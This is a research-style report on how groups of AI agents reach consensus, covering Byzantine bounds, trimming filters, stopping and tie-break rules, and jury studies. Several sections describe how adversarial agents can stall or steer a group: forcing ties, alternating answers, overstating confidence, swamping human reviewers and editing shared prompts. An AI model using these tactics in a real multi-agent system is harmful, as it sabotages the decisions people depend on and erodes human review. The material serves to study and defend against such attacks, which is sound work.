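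Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 how large a group has to be to overcome this. As Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, state the result, exact agreement among *N* participants with *B* Byzantine ones is achievable if and only if:

*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1

Tolerating one faulty agent therefore requires a group of at least four, and tolerating two requires at least seven. A protocol that chooses a value once *q* agents have endorsed it illustrates why. The honest agents must be able to finish without the faulty ones, so *q* can be at most *N* − *B*. Any two groups of *q* agents share at least 2*q* − *N* members, and this overlap must be larger than *B* so that it includes an honest agent, which won't endorse two different values. Putting *q* = *N* − *B* into 2*q* − *N* > *B* gives *N* > 3*B*.

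The theorem shows only that a suitable algorithm exists, so agents that improvise may still fail to agree, however large the honest majority is. It also assumes a harder problem than many AI systems face. If all the agents write in one shared thread, a faulty agent can't tell different agents different things, and a trusted program that counts the votes can produce a decision even if the agents never agree.

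### Agents that couldn't agree on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested what language models do without such an algorithm. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement was valid if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

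In 600 runs without any adversary, the groups reached valid agreement only 41.6% of the time. The rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. The agents lacked a shared rule for choosing among equally good options. They all saw the same proposals, so they would have agreed at once if each had copied the lowest number.

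Qwen3-14B groups agreed less often when their instructions mentioned that Byzantine agents might be present, even though every agent was honest. They reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs with the warning, compared with 75.4% without it. The warning alone can therefore cause some of the disruption that an adversary would want.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversarial agents to eight honest ones, running each setup 25 times. Even one adversary sharply reduced valid agreement. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely stopped with an invalid result. This is good evidence that agreement is easy to block, but the results only weakly suggest that groups are hard to steer, because the adversaries were instructed to prevent agreement rather than to get the group to adopt a particular number.

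The stopping rule also helped the adversaries. With three or four of them in the group, stopping the game took eight votes, two-thirds of the total. If no adversary voted to stop, every honest agent had to, so a single honest agent with doubts could keep the game going. Four adversaries could also have voted to stop early, and then they would have needed only four honest votes to end the game before the honest agents agreed.

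### Discarding the highest and lowest proposals

Anand and Pappas tested a similar game with 15 honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B and a growing number of adversaries. The agents saw only the previous round's proposals, and the game lasted a fixed number of rounds. Without further help, the honest agents often failed to agree even when the group was large enough for the theorem to apply.

The researchers then added a filter from the 1980s literature on approximate agreement. Before an honest agent sees the proposals, software sorts them and discards the *B* lowest and the *B* highest. Suppose seven agents, two of them faulty, propose:

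1, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 49

The filter removes 1 and 20 from the bottom and 24 and 49 from the top, which leaves 21, 22 and 23. It discards two honest proposals along with the two faulty ones because it cannot distinguish between them.

Every number the filter keeps lies within the range of the honest proposals. If the filter keeps a faulty agent's number, it has removed *B* numbers at least as high. At most *B* − 1 of those came from other faulty agents, so at least one came from an honest agent. The same argument applies to the numbers removed at the low end.

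The filter also limits what a faulty agent can gain by sending different numbers to different agents. Suppose the two faulty agents send very high numbers to some honest agents and very low ones to the rest. After filtering, the first group is left with 22, 23 and 24, and the second with 20, 21 and 22. If each agent then adopts the average of its remaining numbers, the first group holds 23 and the second holds 21. The spread among honest agents has halved from four to two, and more rounds reduce it further.

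In the experiment, the filter raised agreement to about 100%. It also worked when the researchers overestimated the number of adversaries and discarded six proposals from each end. The table shows how often the honest agents ended on the same number, with each percentage based on ten trials.

| Adversarial agents | No filter | Six discarded from each end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
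| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The top row shows that resistance to adversaries is only part of the explanation. The filter also makes the task easier when all 15 agents are honest, because discarding twelve proposals leaves at most three to choose from, and those are close together.

The adversaries were also easy to filter out because they were told to push towards the extremes and didn't know about the filter. That is probably why the filter kept working even when there were too many adversaries for the theorem to apply. An adversary that stayed inside the honest range could get past the filter, but it could then pull the group only as far as some honest agent's proposal. There were also few trials, and even 30 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 88%. Anand and Pappas counted any shared number as success, a weaker test than the one Berdoz and colleagues used.

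### When the right answer isn't in the middle

Discarding extremes is safe only if a good answer lies between the honest agents' proposals. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) gave four agents the same staffing problem and one private fact each. For some roles, every fact changed the required number of workers in the same direction, so the correct number lay outside the range of the first estimates. For example, if the baseline is 10 workers and each of the four facts adds 2, every agent starts at 12 and the correct answer is 18. The first agent to add up all the facts would look like an outlier, so a filter would discard its proposal.

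Gao's experiment had no adversaries, but it used newer models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. When agents explained their numbers, the group was accurate and its members agreed to within one worker in 91.7% of runs. When they shared only the numbers, this fell to 3.3%. The poor results with small Qwen and Llama models therefore poorly predict how current models perform when they can share their reasoning.

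An agent can also obstruct such a group by leaving without explaining its estimates. When all members stayed, 43 of 48 groups reached accurate agreement. When one member left unannounced, 41 groups still did if that member had explained its estimates, but only 20 did if it had given just the numbers.

In a harder task with duplicated and cancelled contracts, groups that shared explanations agreed in only 41.7% of runs, but the median of their answers was accurate in 68.3%. So a group can make a good decision without agreeing, as long as the protocol specifies how to combine the answers.

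### Can a filter work on language?

Plans and arguments have no highest or lowest value, so a filter for text needs another way to sort them. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) propose a method in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. The agent discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those it rates below its own, and then revises its answer using the rest. *F* is the largest number of unreliable neighbours the system should withstand.

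The method also works when agents can't all reach one another, provided the network has enough links. For any two non-overlapping sets of agents, at least one set must contain an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside its set. Messages can then still spread after every agent discards *F* of its neighbours' answers.

The guarantee is weaker than it is for numbers. Every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable agent, but the agent keeping the answers does the scoring, so an overconfident agent that is wrong can discard all the corrections it receives.

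Lee and colleagues compared their method with CP-WBFT, which relies on agents' self-reported confidence. In one test, four honest agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries worked on problems from a 2025 mathematics contest. The honest agents' majority was right 93.3% of the time with the new method and 10.0% with CP-WBFT. However, the adversaries always claimed full confidence, which CP-WBFT is especially vulnerable to. The honest agents had also solved every problem before they exchanged messages, so even the new method did slightly worse than no discussion.

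Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tried to certify that agents agree in their reasoning as well as their verdict. Ten GPT-4o mini agents, two of them adversarial, judged whether evidence supported climate claims. Software turned each explanation into a vector and accepted a group of explanations if their vectors were close enough. This check failed against adversaries that gave the same verdict as the honest agents but corrupted the reasoning. Honest explanations varied so much that any distance limit loose enough to accept 90% of them also accepted most of the corrupted ones.

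With a limit that wrongly rejected 5% of honest explanations, a simple comparison of the words used caught 38% to 80% of the corrupted ones, depending on the attack, while the vectors caught at most 8%. An adversary that knew about the comparison could copy the honest agents' vocabulary, but the researchers didn't test that. Making agents answer in a stricter format reduced the variation among honest explanations about twentyfold. Guarantees of this kind are therefore most realistic where the protocol can force answers into a narrow form, such as a number, a choice from a list or a fixed set of fields.

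### When to stop the discussion

A protocol that waits for every agent lets the slowest one hold up the group. In tests by Ruan and colleagues on competition mathematics, the fastest of three models took 5.8 seconds per round on average and the slowest took 370.6 seconds. Their protocol, Aegean, moves on once enough agents have answered. This stops a silent agent from blocking the group but gives fast agents more influence.

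Aegean also requires an answer to keep its support for several rounds, because agents may abandon an early majority answer after reading one another's reasoning. An agent could use this rule to prevent agreement by repeatedly changing its answer. For example, if two of three agents must give the same answer in two successive rounds, and agents 1 and 2 firmly disagree, agent 3 can keep the group from ever agreeing by alternating between their answers. Aegean's guarantees cover agents that stop responding but not agents that deceive.

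A group can deadlock even without an adversary. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026), twelve agents played the jurors from the film *12 Angry Men* under a unanimity rule, and 17 of 18 runs ended without a verdict. The software ended a run after three successive votes in which nobody changed sides, so a lone holdout could cause a deadlock by repeating its vote. In two-thirds of the runs, the agents had instructions to start with eleven votes for guilty and one against, which probably made them more stubborn. The models were GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, with only three runs per setting.

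Stopping at unanimity has the opposite problem, because the agents may all agree on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B discuss questions from eight fields. Of the 1,963 questions on which the models initially disagreed, 23.9% ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer.

Their alternative averages the probabilities that the agents give for each answer and keeps every answer whose average is above a threshold. If only one answer is left, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it usually asks a person to decide. The researchers set the threshold using questions with known answers, so that the correct answer survives about 95% of the time. After the last round, this method would have sent 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers to a person, along with 31.9% of the unanimous right ones.

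That safeguard can also make it easy for one agent to block agreement. In engineering, an answer survived the final threshold with an average probability of only 0.5%. If two of the three agents are certain of one answer, the third can force a human review by giving another answer a probability of 1.5%. In mathematics, where the threshold was 26%, the third agent would have to give the other answer 78%.

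### Who gains when time runs out

If agents know what will happen when they fail to agree, some of them may prefer that outcome to an agreement. This incentive follows from the rules, but no experiment covered here measures who benefits when agreement fails.

| Outcome if there is no agreement | Agents that gain from blocking |
|---|---|
| The current state continues | Those that prefer the current state |
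| A majority vote decides | Those already in the majority |
| One named agent's answer stands | That agent and its supporters |
| A moderator chooses | Those more likely to convince the moderator than the other agents |
| A person decides | Those that want delay, and those with a good case that the group ignores |

The data policy from the section on joint editing shows how much a default can matter. The five agents' ideals are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90 days. Suppose they must agree unanimously, and the current rule of 20 days continues if they don't. That rule is only ten days from the ideal of the agent that wants 30, so that agent will reject anything above 40. If the current rule is 100 days instead, the agent that wants 90 will reject anything below 80. Changing only the default moves the possible agreements from between 20 and 40 days to between 80 and 100.

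Falling back on a majority vote can cancel the protection of a stricter rule. If five agents need four matching votes but a simple majority decides at the deadline, an adversary that always votes for B wins as often as it would under majority rule from the start, unless the extra discussion changes an agent's vote. Agents in the majority have little reason to compromise, because they can wait for the deadline and win.

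Giving the decision to one agent creates a similar incentive. In the early MALLM software that Kaesberg described, the first agent's solution stood if the agents reached the round limit without a result, so the first agent could win by keeping the others divided. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a moderator that chooses the most likely answer after reading the whole discussion. An agent that has failed to convince its peers can then still try to convince the moderator.

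A tie-break rule is also a default, and adversaries can exploit it by forcing a tie. In one case that Xu, Ounis and colleagues tested, five honest agents judged the evidence insufficient and three judged that it supported the claim. Two adversaries joined the three, making the vote five to five. The published tie-break rule favoured "support", so the system certified a verdict that most of the honest agents had rejected.

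Xu, Ounis and colleagues fixed this by requiring the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote, after which the group decided 88% of claims, down from 90%. Two adversaries can add at most two votes to a lead, so a lead of three guarantees that the winner is also ahead among the honest agents. When a three-vote lead was required, the group decided only 72% of claims, or 64% if the adversaries could read the honest agents' answers before voting.

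*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) breaks ties by the agents' stated confidence, which rewards an agent for overstating it. When the agents don't reach consensus, the system can also pass their most confident votes to a person. Human review protects against bad automatic decisions, but reviewers have limited time, so an adversary that blocks consensus on every case can delay urgent work or tire the reviewers until they approve cases without reading them.

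## What do experiments on human groups show about procedure, and do they apply to AI agents?

A unanimity rule lets one member block a decision, but it may also change how the group talks before it votes. Researchers have studied such effects in people for decades, mostly with mock juries and committees. Some of their experiments now have close counterparts that use AI agents.

### How juries behave when they need fewer votes

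Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington published one of the largest jury experiments in *Inside the Jury* (1983). They recruited 828 people from real jury pools in Massachusetts and formed 69 juries of twelve. Every jury watched the same three-hour re-enactment of a murder trial, in which a man had stabbed another outside a bar. A third of the juries needed all twelve votes for a verdict, a third needed ten and a third needed eight. Saltzburg (1985), in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*, a review of the book, gives the results:

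| | 12 votes needed | 10 votes needed | 8 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree murder | 0 juries | 5 juries | 1 jury |
| Second-degree murder | 13 juries | 13 juries | 13 juries |
| Manslaughter | 7 juries | 5 juries | 8 juries |
| No verdict | 3 juries | 0 juries | 1 jury |
| Average deliberation | 138 minutes | 103 minutes | 75 minutes |

The voting rule changed the discussion more than the verdicts. When a jury didn't need every vote, members of small factions spoke less and large factions gained supporters faster. Moss (1984), in *Book Review*, adds that in over 30% of the unanimous juries, the final verdict differed from the one a faction of eight had backed earlier. Under the eight-vote rule, those juries could have stopped at the earlier verdict. The unanimous juries also made a quarter of their corrections of factual and legal errors after the largest faction had reached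 eight members.

Hastie, Penrod and Pennington considered the six first-degree verdicts mistakes, because the legal experts they consulted favoured second-degree murder. Saltzburg disagrees, arguing that the evidence could support any verdict from first-degree murder to acquittal, and that the result of the real trial may have influenced the experts.

The evidence that the rule caused the harsh verdicts is also weak. The ten-vote juries happened to start with more jurors who favoured first-degree murder. Among juries that started with at least four such jurors, that verdict was reached by none of the five juries that needed a unanimous vote and by four of the eleven others. If the rule made no difference, chance alone would put all four among the eleven 18% of the time.

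The researchers also noticed two styles of deliberation. "Verdict-driven" juries began with a ballot and then argued in factions. "Evidence-driven" juries first tried to agree on what had happened and voted late. Evidence-driven juries were more thorough, and the book recommends that judges ask juries to begin with the evidence. But the juries chose their own style, so the evidence-driven ones may have been more thorough because careful jurors prefer to start with the evidence.

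### Who speaks when every vote counts

A decision rule can also change who takes part. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, each with zero to five women. The groups discussed how to redistribute money that they would later earn, then decided by secret ballot under either majority rule or unanimity. An equal share of talking time would be 20% each.

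| Women in the group | Each woman's share, majority rule | Each woman's share, unanimity | Each man's share, majority rule | Each man's share, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 17.9% | 21.8% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 17.6% | 22.2% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 17.3% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 17.8% | 18.3% | 28.9% |

Requiring unanimity helped whoever was most outnumbered. It brought a lone woman close to an equal share, but it gave a lone man far more than an equal share.

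Afterwards, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. Where men outnumbered women, a woman was named most often in 25% of groups under unanimity and 13% under majority rule. Where women outnumbered men, the figures were 53% and 73%. Karpowitz and colleagues estimate that differences in speaking time account for 59% of the combined effect of the decision rule and the number of women on the gender gap in perceived influence.

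These votes measure reputation, and a member with a good reputation may not have changed the decision. The samples were also small, with six to ten groups for each combination of rule and number of women. For AI agents, a fixed rotation equalises the number of turns but not message length. If a model picks the next speaker, an outnumbered agent may get fewer turns too.

### Can unanimity convict more innocent people?

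*Convicting the Innocent* (1998), by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, argues that requiring a unanimous verdict can make juries more likely to convict innocent defendants, even though a single juror can prevent a conviction. This can happen when jurors vote strategically and don't talk first. A juror's vote affects the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who takes those votes as evidence of guilt may vote to convict despite private doubts.

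Suppose each of five jurors has one clue, which is right 70% of the time. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the jurors consider convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and a conviction requires all five votes. If the others follow their clues, a juror whose clue suggests innocence can affect the verdict only when the other four clues suggest guilt. Those four clues together outweigh the juror's own, so the juror votes to convict.

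If every juror did this, though, votes to convict would carry no information. The jurors have no reason to change their behaviour when those with a clue of innocence vote to convict with a probability *s* that satisfies:

((0.7 + 0.3*s*) ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*s*))⁴ = 0.7 ÷ 0.3

The left side measures how strongly four votes to convict indicate guilt, and the right side measures how strongly the juror's own clue indicates innocence. The solution is *s* = 0.58.

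| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, jurors follow their clues | 16.3% | 83.7% |
| Unanimity, jurors follow their clues | 0.2% | 16.8% |
| Unanimity, jurors vote strategically | 17.8% | 51.2% |

Strategic voting thus makes an innocent defendant slightly more likely to be convicted under unanimity than under majority rule. The gap widens as the number of jurors grows, with the rate of wrongful convictions falling towards zero under majority rule but approaching 22.7% under unanimity.

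Discussion undermines this argument. If jurors who want the same outcome share their clues, they all have the same evidence and will support the same verdict under either rule. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) tested the effect of discussion under simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, in groups whose members had either common or conflicting interests. The rules led to clearly different outcomes without discussion, as the theory predicts, but free discussion reduced the differences considerably and improved decisions under every rule.

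*Deliberative Voting* gives a theoretical reason. In many settings, deliberation makes the same outcomes possible under every rule in a large class of non-unanimous rules. But members still have to share what they know. In the experiment in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, members knew that their preferences differed. Lying was uncommon overall, but the more sophisticated participants lied consistently.

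AI agents showed a similar pattern when they divided goods in the experiment by Cho and colleagues. Over the first three rounds, groups using the five non-unanimous rules averaged between 64% and 77% of the highest possible total benefit. By the tenth round, the gap between these rules had narrowed to three percentage points, while groups that required unanimity remained far behind. But the agents exchanged messages under every rule, so the narrowing may have come from repeated voting rather than discussion.

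### Central members, Delphi and nominal groups

When people estimate a number, the network that connects them can matter more than the decision rule. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola had groups of 40 people make estimates, see those of their contacts and revise their own. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became reliably more accurate. In centralised networks, where one person was connected to all the others, the average was more likely to get worse.

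The averaging model from the section on measuring influence shows how much influence the central person can have. Suppose each person gives half the weight to their own estimate and splits the other half equally among their contacts. In a network of 40 where everyone else's only contact is the central person, the central person's first estimate makes up 50% of the final consensus, and each of the others makes up 1.3%. If everyone has the same number of contacts, each estimate makes up 2.5%.

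According to Becker, Brackbill and Centola, the decentralised groups improved because people with more accurate estimates revised them less, which gave those estimates more influence. Equal weights alone can't explain the improvement, because simple averaging would leave the group's average where it started. More accurate AI agents may not revise their answers less. In the crop-disease study from the section on persuasion, the agent that changed its verdict least was among the less accurate ones.

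Two older procedures are designed to keep forceful members from dominating. In the Delphi method, experts answer privately, a coordinator returns an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. In the nominal group technique, members write down ideas in silence, present them in turn, discuss them and then vote privately.

In a 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared published results. Delphi groups did better than a statistical combination of separate answers in twelve studies, worse in two and about equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

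Both methods are easy to copy with AI agents, and Kaesberg and colleagues found that separate first drafts improved accuracy. But the benefit depends on members having different things to contribute, and copies of one model may not have them. The Delphi coordinator decides what goes into the summary, so an adversarial coordinator would have great influence over the group.

### When shared facts outweigh private ones

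A group can also fail because its members don't mention what only they know. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a test for this, now called the hidden-profile task. The facts that all members know favour a wrong option. The other facts are divided among the members, and the group can identify the right option only by combining them.

For example, suppose five agents must choose between A and B. There are five equally important facts in favour of A, and each agent knows a different one. There are three in favour of B, and all the agents know them. Each agent sees one reason for A and three for B, so they vote unanimously for B. If they shared all their facts first, they would see five reasons for A and three for B, and A would win.

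Discussion doesn't easily correct this, because a shared fact has more chances to come up. If each of *n* members mentions any given fact they know with probability *p*, the group hears a fact that *k* members know with probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.3, the chance that a fact is mentioned is 83% if all five agents know it and 30% if only one does. An agent needs to hear at least three of the other four private facts before A looks better, which happens 8.4% of the time.

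*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested both people and AI agents on such tasks. In one, four village leaders choose where to evacuate. They must combine their private facts to work out that water from a dam threatens one route and a fire blocks another. On three tasks, the study compared 24 human groups that chatted for 15 minutes with GPT-4.1 groups that talked for 15 rounds.

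| Correct answers | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Divided facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Divided facts, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All the facts, no discussion | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap between divided and complete information for people, but only 31% for the agents. The agents reasoned better than people when they had all the facts, but were worse at pooling them. Fifteen rounds was also the best of the four discussion lengths that Li and colleagues tried with GPT-4.1. After 20 rounds, accuracy was only 13.3%.

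Li and colleagues then tested 15 models on 65 tasks. Groups averaged 30.1% when the facts were divided among their agents, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, scoring 67.1%, compared with about 98% when it had all the facts. Some of these models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may share more information. The newer models in Gao's staffing problem usually did so when they could explain their numbers.

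To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues changed the procedure on 18 of the tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A separate agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message contains all its information | 92.6% | 98.2% |

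The agents could clearly use the facts once they had them. A summary helped GPT-4.1 much less, probably because a summary can't include a fact that nobody has mentioned.

The third procedure resembles an evidence-driven jury. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason the leading option may be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty. Unlike the juries, these agents didn't choose their own style, so the experiment is better evidence that the procedure itself helps. However, it doesn't separate the effect of sharing facts from the effect of criticising the leading option.

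The gains may also look larger than they would in general. In ordinary discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 17.3% on these 18 tasks but 55.0% on the full set of 65. The new procedure's 72.7% is a much smaller improvement over 55.0% than over 17.3%.

Human groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to prevent hasty agreement. In groups of four GPT-4.1 agents, instructing one to dissent raised accuracy on three tasks from 23.3% to 49.2%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. A dissenter can disrupt a group that was already sharing its facts well, so advice for human committees may not help every model.

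### Which human findings carry over to AI agents?

Like human groups, AI groups clearly can neglect private facts. They can also conform, although perhaps for a different reason. *Jury Decision Making*, a review of jury research, reports that the first-ballot majority gets its verdict more than 90% of the time. Initial majorities also usually won in the three-agent groups that Batra and colleagues studied.

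People sometimes agree in public with a group decision they privately oppose. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans analysed data from nearly 3,500 jurors in real criminal cases. Over a third would have voted against their jury's verdict if the decision had been theirs alone. A secret ballot can reveal such disagreement because it removes the pressure of a public vote.

That remedy may help AI agents less. Knop, Hendriks and Sturm (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration*, classified remarks by their role in the discussion and compared AI groups with human ones. When an agent asked for its peers' opinions, they quickly agreed and skipped the critical discussion typical of people. The agents also showed few of the emotional and social cues found in human groups. Knop and colleagues conclude that the result resembles a failure of human groups but doesn't come from pressure between members. If an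 agent's answer changes because of the text it has read, a secret vote after the discussion will still reflect that text. Agents can avoid this by voting privately before the discussion.

Agents also don't get tired, and they lose nothing by repeating themselves. Over ten rounds, the messages in Cho and colleagues' experiment became 84% longer and up to 90% similar to those of the round before. In the mock-jury experiment, by contrast, people who hadn't reached a verdict by the end of the day had to return the next day, which gave a holdout a reason to give in. Only three of the 23 juries that had to be unanimous failed to reach a verdict. Ersoz's AI jurors almost always deadlocked, though their instructions and the stopping rule probably contributed.

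Social status also works differently for AI agents. People bring their status into a group, and in the mock juries, those with more education and higher incomes tended to be more persuasive. An agent has status only if its prompt, its memory or the system's records provide it. A developer can remove an agent's title by deleting one line, while a jury cannot remove a juror's profession. But a system that stores each agent's track record gives agents a lasting status.

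Groups of identical copies have no close human equivalent. Moss gives the example of a juror who grew up where many men carry knives and so may not see a knife as a sign of a planned killing, while a juror from a wealthier area might. Such differences let jurors question one another's assumptions. Twelve copies of one model would probably all make the same assumption, so findings about the benefits of a large jury may not apply to them.

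Developers can also change every member of an AI group at once. In tests on three of the hidden-profile tasks, Li and colleagues changed only the prompt given to GPT-4.1 agents. Accuracy ranged from 1.7% when the prompt asked for a conflictual style to 46.7% when it told agents to share all their information. An adversary who can edit the shared prompt could therefore greatly reduce the group's accuracy without controlling any votes.
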